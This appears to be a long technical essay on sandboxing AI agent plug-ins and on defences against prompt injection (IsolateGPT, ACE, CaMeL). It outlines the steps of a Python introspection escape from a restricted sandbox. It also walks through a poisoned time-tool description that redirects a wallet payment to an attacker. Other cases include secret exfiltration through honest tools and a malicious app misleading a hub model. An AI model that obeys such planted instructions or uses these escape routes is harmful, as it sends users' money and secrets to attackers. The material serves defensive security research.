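Ordinary Python has no such boundary between two pieces of code in the same program. A developer might try to confine a plug-in by removing built-in functions such as `open`. But a Python program can inspect its own objects, and this gives the plug-in a way around the restriction:

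1. Any value, even an empty list, leads to its class.
2. That class leads to `object`, the base of all Python classes.
3. `object` can list the other classes the program has loaded.
4. One of these usually belongs to the `os` module, and its functions give access to the module's command for running other programs.

The developer could block this route, but there are others, because Python's designers meant programs to be able to inspect themselves.

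Node's `vm` module has a similar weakness. It runs code with separate global variables but in the same isolate. If the host passes in an ordinary object, such as a list of settings, the plug-in can follow the object's `constructor` property back to a host function that turns text into code. Node's developers warn that `vm` is not a security mechanism. The vm2 library was meant to block such routes, but researchers kept finding new ones, and its maintainer discontinued the project in 2023.

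A host can confine Python code more reliably by running the whole Python interpreter inside WebAssembly. One version of Red Hat's code-execution sandbox does this.

### IronClaw's tools

IronClaw, the agent host that runs tools as WebAssembly, uses Wasmtime. docs.rs' *ironclaw 0.22.0*, documentation in the program's source code, describes a design in which a weather lookup would work roughly as follows:

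1. IronClaw creates a new instance of the tool, with up to 10 megabytes of memory by default.
2. The tool asks the host to fetch a forecast from a web address.
3. The host checks the address against the tool's list of allowed addresses.
4. The host adds the weather service's key to the request and sends it, so the tool never receives the key.
5. The host scans the response for secrets before passing it to the tool.

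The tool can read files only by calling a host function that is limited to the agent's workspace. IronClaw creates a new instance for every call, so the tool can't keep one user's data in memory until the next call. It also limits how many instructions a tool can run and for how long, so it can stop an endless loop, which would freeze OpenClaw's Gateway.

IronClaw's tools have to send every web request through the host, so IronClaw can check the full address. Its allow list can therefore include the beginning of a path as well as the site's name. This might restrict a tool to one GitHub repository, which AgentBound's firewall can't do. The list wouldn't have stopped the hidden copies of e-mails sent through Postmark, because the extra recipient was in the body of the request.

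Pirch and colleagues note that IronClaw uses this sandbox only for tools it calls directly, not for tools it reaches through an MCP server. If a user installs a weather tool as a local MCP server, it can open the user's files unless something else restricts its process.

### Servers that need a native process

Most existing MCP servers would need changes before they could run as WebAssembly. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandScope, a tool that runs servers and checks whether data such as passwords appears in their results. SandScope uses WebAssembly for programs that support it and runs the others as ordinary processes. Its developers recommend adding a sandbox such as Docker or bubblewrap for servers the user doesn't trust.

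The SandScope evaluation used 30 small programs written in Go, Python, Rust and TypeScript. Twelve ran directly as WebAssembly, three needed an adapter, and 15 ran only as native processes. In each language, the number of native programs matched the number that used MCP, so apparently none of the MCP servers ran as WebAssembly.

SandScope also ran most popular MCP servers natively. Of the 91 repositories it tried to run, 54 were JavaScript npm packages and 24 were in Python. Only 35 completed the test, but most failures came from building or starting the servers, so the result doesn't show how many could run as WebAssembly.

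A server written in JavaScript or Python would need WebAssembly versions of its language runtime and any compiled libraries it uses. Firefox's developers could recompile libraries because they had the source code. Even so, Mozilla found some components unsuitable because they shared too much memory with the browser or couldn't tolerate the slowdown.

Other plug-ins have to control programs outside the sandbox. Tan and colleagues collected descriptions of 1,127 tools. They classified 348 as browser automation and 62 as running shell commands or other programs. A host could give a WebAssembly plug-in a function for controlling a browser, but the browser would still need a process and a sandbox.

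### The cost of a WebAssembly call

Calls to plug-ins that can run as WebAssembly take very little time. *WasmLens* (Van Kenhove, Verlinde and colleagues, 2026) measured a small ride-hailing application made of six components. One component looked for a driver and asked again after each refusal, so the researchers could add calls without changing the rest of the work. Each extra call took about 1.6 microseconds. A complete request with six crossings took 238 microseconds, including the application's own work.

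A program that checks 10,000 records one at a time would spend about 0.02 seconds on calls at 1.6 microseconds each, compared with 0.2 seconds using cMCP's C server and 9.5 seconds using its Python server.

The WebAssembly figure applies to small messages between components that are already running. IronClaw creates a new instance for every call, which takes extra time. Creating a sandbox took about a millisecond in the research version of Firefox. At that speed, 10,000 new instances would take 10 seconds, about as long as the calls to the Python server.

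Busy services benefit more from faster calls. Gilbert and colleagues adapted a hotel-booking application to run its components either in separate containers or together in one process. The application stopped keeping up at 2,500 requests per second in separate containers, but in one process it was still keeping up at 12,000, the highest rate they tested. The original version, written in Go and also split between containers, stopped keeping up at 8,000.

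### When the sandbox fails

A plug-in that escapes an in-process sandbox is already in the host's memory, along with any passwords there. In April 2026, Wasmtime's developers published 12 security advisories at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. Two were for critical flaws that could allow an escape. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the team found 11 of the 12 problems, including both critical ones, in a three-week search using language models.

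Neither critical flaw affected Wasmtime's default compiler, Cranelift, on x86-64 processors, the combination that production systems have mostly used. One was in Winch, a newer compiler. Hosts have to choose Winch deliberately, according to Julia's *Wasmtime with Winch compiler backend on aarch64 may allow a sandbox-escaping memory* (2026), a security notice for users of the Julia programming language.

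The other critical flaw was in Cranelift on 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in recent Macs. A second notice, Julia's *Wasmtime* (2026), explains that the flaw didn't affect hosts that used Wasmtime's default protections against Spectre. Researchers had formally verified the affected part of Cranelift, checking its rules mathematically, but nobody had updated the verification after a later change introduced the bug. When the team updated it, the verification found the bug.

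The team released fixes with the advisories, but a host normally includes its own copy of the runtime, so users of an agent depend on its developers to update that copy. Attackers too can search for such flaws with language models, so a delay of several weeks may be dangerous.

Timing attacks such as Spectre are harder to rule out, because they can read across the boundary even if the runtime has no bugs. Narayan and colleagues thought their sandbox would make such attacks harder but did not try to prevent them. Wasmtime includes some defences. IronClaw creates a new instance for each call, but the host's passwords stay in the same address space. It also gives tools a function for reading the time, which could help an attacker if the clock is precise enough.

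### A sandbox inside a restricted process

Firefox restricts what the process that displays a web page can access on the computer, and uses RLBox to confine individual libraries inside that process. Mozilla explains that attackers often combine two flaws, one to take over the page's process and another to escape from it. An attacker who hijacks a confined font library first has to break out of RLBox, and even then has only the limited access of the page's process.

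An agent host could use a similar arrangement by running WebAssembly plug-ins together in one restricted process, separate from the host. WebAssembly would keep the plug-ins from reading each other's memory, which Visual Studio Code's shared extension host doesn't do. If a plug-in escaped from WebAssembly, it could interfere with the other plug-ins, but the operating system would still block its access to the SSH key.

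This would add a message between processes to each tool call, but it could use less memory than running each plug-in in its own process. In the Firefox tests, each additional in-process sandbox used 1.6 megabytes on average, compared with 2.4 megabytes for a separate process.

The host should keep passwords and the list of allowed addresses outside the plug-ins' process. Otherwise, a plug-in that escaped from WebAssembly could read the passwords or add an attacker's website to the list.

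## Can an isolated plug-in still steer the agent through its model?

A host can compile a weather plug-in to WebAssembly and run it in a restricted process, so the plug-in can't read the host's memory or open the user's files. But its description and results still enter the language model's context, alongside text from every other plug-in. If the model follows an instruction in the weather plug-in's text, it may make a call that the plug-in couldn't make itself.

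Browsers also pass text from one party to another, and extensions sometimes mishandle it, as Speeddial did with page titles. Speeddial's author could fix this by converting a few special characters, because browsers follow exact rules about which text counts as a script. But no such rules separate instructions from information in a model's context. The model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the forecast as one sequence of text, and any sentence in it can affect what the model does next.

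A process boundary does protect part of the context. A malicious plug-in inside the host's process could rewrite the user's request, or another tool's results, before the host sends them to the model. A plug-in in a separate process can only add its own text. It also can't read the rest of the context directly, but it can try to get it through the model. For instance, it could use the description of get_weather to request a summary of the conversation as a second argument.

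### A time tool that redirects payments

One of the attacks that AgentBound failed to stop, test B.2, used a server that tells the time. The attack also needs an honest server that controls a cryptocurrency wallet. Suppose a user has installed both and wants to pay a friend:

1. The host starts each server in its own container. The wallet server may contact the payment network, while the time server needs almost no access to anything.
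2. The host asks both servers for their tools. The time tool's description starts normally and then adds an "important use note". Whenever the model uses the wallet's transfer tool, the note says, it should redirect the money to a "privacy proxy" at an address the attacker has chosen.
3. The host adds both servers' descriptions to the context.
4. The user gives the friend's address and asks for a transfer. The model follows the note and calls the wallet tool with the attacker's address.
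5. The wallet server makes the payment.

The attack needs only the time tool's description, so the model never has to call the tool. The containers have nothing to block, because the time server opens no forbidden file and contacts no forbidden site, and the wallet server uses only the service it is supposed to use. Bühler and colleagues call this a puppet attack. They say AgentBound does not try to prevent attacks that change only the model's reasoning or output.

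Asking the user to approve each call could help here because, unlike the hidden recipient in the Postmark case, the attacker's address is already in the call when the host displays it. The user would still have to notice that two long strings of letters and digits differ.

### How often models follow a poisoned description

Whether step 4 happens depends on the model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested agents connected to two MCP servers, each running as its own process. The honest server could read and write files and send web requests. The malicious server offered tools with poisoned text, usually in their descriptions. In most cases the text was meant to make the model read a file containing a secret and send it to a test server that the researchers controlled.

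One test ran 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 setups. Eleven setups were agent frameworks (libraries for building agents), and the twelfth used OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. The attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of the runs that produced a result. The success rate was 0.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 12.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 49.7 percent for Amazon's Nova Pro.

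The choice of framework usually mattered much less, because no framework checked the descriptions before passing them to the model. Nine of the 12 setups had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. Two frameworks did better, but by accident. Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with the same name, which stopped attacks that copied an honest tool's name. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing requests that the attacks depended on.

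The attacks counted as successful varied widely in severity. Of the 2,113 successful attacks, 255 delivered the secret to the test server and 487 contacted that server without delivering it. In the remaining 1,371, the model made a call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the test server. Most of those calls went to the malicious server's own tools, which were dummies that sent nothing.

In the attacks that reached the test server, the malicious server got the model to send web requests through the honest server's tool, using the honest server's permissions. A sandbox that denied the malicious server all access to files and the network would therefore not have stopped these attacks.

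Newer models are not always safer. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that MCPTox, an earlier set of tests on 45 real MCP servers, found more capable models were often easier to exploit. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the three newest Claude models followed fewer than 2 percent of the attacks, compared with 12.5 and 14.5 percent for two older ones. Mistral Large 3, however, followed 43.7 percent, up from 21.6 percent for Mistral Large 2.

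A model can also recognise an attack and carry it out anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out only ten attacks, but in four of those runs it first identified the text as a prompt injection.

A host could scan descriptions for suspicious phrases before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built such a scanner, which caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly rejected 7.2 percent of 125 harmless descriptions. These attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who can keep rewording a description until it gets past the scanner and steers the model would probably succeed more often.

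### Is the context a kind of memory?

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. The context corresponds to memory, tools to system calls, skills to programs, and the software that runs the agent to the kernel. The model corresponds to a user the system cannot trust, because someone may have deceived that user.

The agents Pirch and colleagues studied put every tool's result into the same context, so they resemble a computer whose programs all share one memory.

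The researchers tried sixteen attacks on OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot (an agent with a deliberately small codebase) and NemoClaw (Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox). They restored each agent's virtual machine to a clean state before every test and used a monitor in the Linux kernel to record what the agent actually did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The model was Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download.

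All sixteen attacks succeeded on OpenClaw and seven succeeded on IronClaw, but only five of the sixteen involve a skill. In the other eleven, the attacker is a person who can send the agent messages. For example, one user asks the agent for a secret that another user told it.

| Agent | Successful attacks through a skill (of 5) | Successful attacks by another person (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 5 | 11 |
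| IronClaw | 0 | 7 |
| Nanobot | 4 | 3 |
| NemoClaw | 5 | 6 |

None of the five skill attacks succeeded against IronClaw, but only one of them applied to it. NemoClaw puts a sandbox around the whole agent, but this sandbox does not separate the skills inside it from one another. It protected the agent's program files and the user's credentials, yet all five skill attacks still worked.

The five skill attacks also differ in how much they depend on the model's context. In one, the agent reads a file containing a hidden instruction and runs the command it finds there, so the attack works entirely through the model. In the other four, a skill downloads and runs another program, reads a second skill's private file, overwrites the agent's memory file or evades its security audit. Separate restrictions on each skill's files and programs could prevent much of this. The memory file attack depends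 partly on the context, since the skill changes the file on disk but the agent later adds its contents to the context.

OpenClaw's sixteen failures are therefore better evidence of missing restrictions than of the danger of a shared context. They also depended partly on the model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only five worked without changes, and the hidden command was not among them. The researchers did not adapt the failed attacks to the new model, so some might have worked if they had. On IronClaw, six of the seven successful attacks still worked with GPT-5.5.

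Pirch and colleagues point out a limit to the comparison with memory. An operating system can mark part of memory as data, which stops the processor from running anything stored there as a program. Nobody has found a reliable way to do this with a model's context. Labels such as "the following text is only a forecast" are themselves text, and the model may ignore them. A host that can't make text harmless within a context can try to keep it out of contexts where it could do damage.

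### A separate model for each app

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, built a system that divides the context in this way. They presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Each third-party app runs in its own process with its own instance of the language model. A central program, the hub, passes messages between the apps. Suppose a user asks the agent to e-mail a report that is stored on a cloud drive:

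1. A model in the hub reads the request and the descriptions of the installed apps. It chooses the e-mail app for the main task and expects that app to need the cloud drive.
2. The hub starts a process for the e-mail app. The model in this process receives the e-mail app's description and its past conversations, plus any other data the user agrees to share.
3. The e-mail app's model works out that it needs a file. Ordinary code in the same process asks the hub for an app that can supply one.
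4. The hub replies with the format that the request and the answer must have, including the type of each piece of data. It doesn't reveal which app will answer.
5. The e-mail app sends its request in that format. The hub rejects a malformed request and shows a valid one to the user for approval.
6. The cloud-drive app's own model handles the request, and its answer returns through the hub, again with the user's approval.

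The operating system limits each process's system calls, memory and processor time, and an app can contact only its own web domain. If an app makes a request that was not in the hub's plan, the hub adds a warning to the permission dialog. The user can grant permission once, for a session or permanently, but cannot grant permanent permission for irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail.

In one test, an incoming e-mail contained instructions to send sensitive documents from the user's cloud drive to an attacker and then delete the evidence. A comparison system with one shared context did both. In IsolateGPT, the e-mail app's model received the same instructions, but the cloud drive was in another process and the hub asked the user before passing on the request.

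Wu and colleagues then tried 1,598 attacks in which apps attempted to take over other apps or steal data from them or from the system. Without isolation, 20.2 percent succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 percent (about 120 attacks) led to permission requests, all with a warning. These attacks could still have gone ahead if users had approved the requests, but none would have if users had rejected every request with a warning. The test included only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the same warning would appear for harmless requests. Users who often see false warnings may start to ignore them.

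Wu and colleagues measured the attack rates on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and many attacks from that period no longer work on current models. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) selected cases from existing tests and found that none succeeded against a recent model, even without a defence. Newly written cases succeeded 17.5 percent of the time. IsolateGPT's figures show that dividing the context helped with a model that was easy to fool, but they can't be used to predict how many attacks this would stop today.

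### The time taken by additional models

IsolateGPT completed tasks as accurately as the comparison system but took longer. About three quarters of the queries took less than 30 percent more time. The increase was much larger when a query needed several apps.

| Type of query | Shared context | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
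| Apps that exchange data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Queries with several apps took about twice as long as in the comparison system, a slowdown similar to the one for pages in Gazelle, the research browser. The process boundaries added little to the delay. Running the apps' code took 0.003 seconds of the 65.3-second total. Planning took 54 seconds with the apps' separate models, compared with 28 seconds with the comparison system's single model.

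Dividing the context, unlike adding a process boundary, adds model steps, which are usually the slowest part of an agent's work. It also makes the model more expensive to use. IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much on a sample of a tenth of the queries.

Some of the delay is avoidable. The tests started every app from scratch, whereas a real system could keep apps running. Each app's model also planned with every function in the system as an option. Faster models would shorten the wait too, but the isolated version would still need more steps than the shared one.

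### Attacks through the hub

The hub needs some information from the apps to coordinate them, and its own model can become the new shared context. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated three attacks that exploit this. In each, the user wants to compare fares from two ride-hailing apps, the honest MetroHail and the malicious QuickRide.

- QuickRide returned a message claiming that all fare apps were compromised and served illegal purposes. The hub stopped before it had asked MetroHail for a fare, and told the user that there had been a technical problem.
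- QuickRide returned instructions to report an inflated fare for MetroHail. The hub's model obeyed, so the user saw a false price for the honest app.
- QuickRide's description told the hub's planner to leave MetroHail out. The user received only QuickRide's fare and had no sign that anything was missing.

Wu and colleagues had tested a very similar pair of apps, and IsolateGPT reported both fares correctly. In their test, the malicious app's instructions reached only that app's own model, whereas Li and colleagues got theirs into text that the hub's models read. Wu and colleagues also assumed that someone would check app descriptions before the apps entered a store. Browser extension stores make similar checks, and malicious code has passed them several times.

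None of the three attacks broke through a process boundary. QuickRide changed what the hub's model did with the two apps, but it never read MetroHail's memory or altered its reply.

### What has to cross between contexts

An operating system can keep two programs apart indefinitely if they don't need to interact. But people use agents largely to connect things, so some of one plug-in's output usually has to reach another. For example, if a user wants next week's forecast in a spreadsheet, the forecast has to get from the weather plug-in to the spreadsheet plug-in.

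The danger depends on the type of data the plug-in returns. A host could require the weather plug-in to return the temperature as a number and the conditions as one word from a fixed list. Such a reply would have no room for an instruction, and ordinary code could check its format without asking the user. The plug-in could still return the wrong temperature, just as QuickRide could lie about its own fare, but it couldn't tell the model to forward anyone's e-mails.

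Many plug-ins return something that doesn't fit a fixed list, such as a translation or the text of a web page. IsolateGPT leaves the user to check such text, because Wu and colleagues knew of no foolproof way to detect malicious instructions automatically. It may have to interrupt the user for consent three times in a single exchange between two apps: when an app asks for a function, when it sends its request and when the other app replies. Permission for a whole session reduces these interruptions, but it also covers whatever a hijacked app asks for during the rest of that session.

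The hub's warnings work best when an attack involves an app that the task doesn't need. If the user has asked to send a file from the cloud drive, the hub's plan includes a file request from the e-mail app. A malicious e-mail could make the app request a different file, and that request would still match the plan. The user would have to notice the wrong file name in a dialog that looked normal.

Dividing the context limits how far an attack spreads. An instruction in an e-mail reaches the e-mail app's model and goes no further unless the hub or the user lets it through. This is useful when plug-ins rarely work together, but it helps less when they constantly exchange free text, because the user must either read everything or approve it without reading.

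### Tracking data outside the model

Some designs transfer part of this checking from the user to ordinary code. One of them is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues first described in 2025. It uses one language model to plan the task and another to read untrusted text. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the tools' results. If the user asks the agent to e-mail Ana a summary of the forecast, the planning model might write this program:

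```python
forecast = get_weather("San Francisco, CA")
summary = reading_model("Summarise this", forecast)
send_email("ana@example.com", summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program one line at a time. Suppose the weather service's reply includes an instruction to forward the user's latest e-mails to a stranger. The reading model receives this instruction but has no tools, so the most harm it can do is write a bad summary. The planning model, which could act on the instruction, never receives it. The program has no line that reads the user's e-mails, and nothing in the reply can add one.

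The interpreter also records where each value came from. It marks `forecast` as coming from the weather tool and gives `summary` the same mark, because the reading model produced it from the forecast. Before a tool call, the interpreter can check these marks against a set of rules. In the version tested in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), for instance, the recipient or amount of a payment had to come from a trusted field. Ana's address passes such a rule because the user supplied it. If the program had taken the address from a web page, the interpreter could have refused to send the message.

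Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to several specialised agents. They attempted 949 attacks on each of five models. The table shows the share that succeeded without CaMeL, with CaMeL running separately in each agent, and with an extended version that also protects messages between agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
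|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL all used the same gap. In one task, the user wanted the agents to read two people's websites and send both people feedback, and one of the websites contained a malicious instruction. The coordinating agent included text derived from that website in its message to the chat agent. The chat agent treated the message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the malicious instruction and followed it. The extended version of CaMeL sends the coordinating agent's instruction separately from the website's text, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the coordinating agent's instruction.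 The same gap could appear if an agent called a plug-in that contained its own agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the rules about where values come from, so their results measure only the protection that comes from fixing the plan in advance. They also caution against reading too much into GPT-5.5's perfect score. In large tests, attackers who adapt their text to a particular model have had some success against every leading model.

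### Tasks that a fixed plan can't handle

CaMeL's main disadvantage is that agents complete fewer tasks. The planning model has to write a program to handle results it hasn't received, so it needs their exact format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format to every tool description. A request such as "read my to-do list and do what it says" is even harder to handle, because the right plan depends on text that CaMeL withholds from the planning model.

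On 112 industrial maintenance and data tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extended version lowered the average success rate by another 3.2 points, but by less than one point for those two models. Stronger models seem to plan ahead better, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

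Losses were larger in other recent tests. On the new attack cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5 to 2.5 percent, but the agent completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from incoming text, let 7.5 percent of the attacks succeed and kept task completion at 90 percent. These percentages would fit a set of 40 cases, where the two defences would differ by two successful attacks. Given these figures, many users would choose PromptArmor for everyday work, though CaMeL's stricter separation may be worth the lost tasks for an agent that can make payments.

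*CapLite* (2026) tested small language models and found that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, while CapLite, the paper's own design, let through none. CapLite also completed as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens, so strict enforcement doesn't have to use as many tokens as CaMeL does.

Tracking is harder if the same model reads untrusted text and chooses the next action. The text may then influence the choice without any of its words appearing in the resulting call. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES, another system that labels data by its origin. FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which untrusted data affected an action indirectly, and raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 cases where the data had no effect. CaMeL avoids much of this difficulty because its planning model never reads untrusted data, though a tool's result can still determine which planned branch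 the program takes.

CaMeL has a different weakness against the time tool in test B.2. Its planning model reads the tool descriptions, which CaMeL treats as trusted, so the "important use note" would reach the one model that can choose a payment's recipient. If the planning model followed the note, it would write the attacker's address into the program, and the interpreter would treat the address as trusted because it came from the plan.

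Li and colleagues designed ACE to close this gap. Its first planner receives only the user's request. It defines the functions it needs, such as one that transfers an amount to an address, and writes a program that uses them. A second stage then looks for installed apps that can perform each function, checking every app separately. The time tool's description could at most affect whether ACE rated that tool as suitable for a function. It couldn't change the friend's address, which was in the program before any model read the description.

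But ACE can't guarantee that the friend gets the money. The wallet plug-in receives the correct address and then runs its own code. If the wallet's developer is the attacker, the plug-in can replace the address after every check on the model has finished, much as the Postmark server added a hidden recipient.
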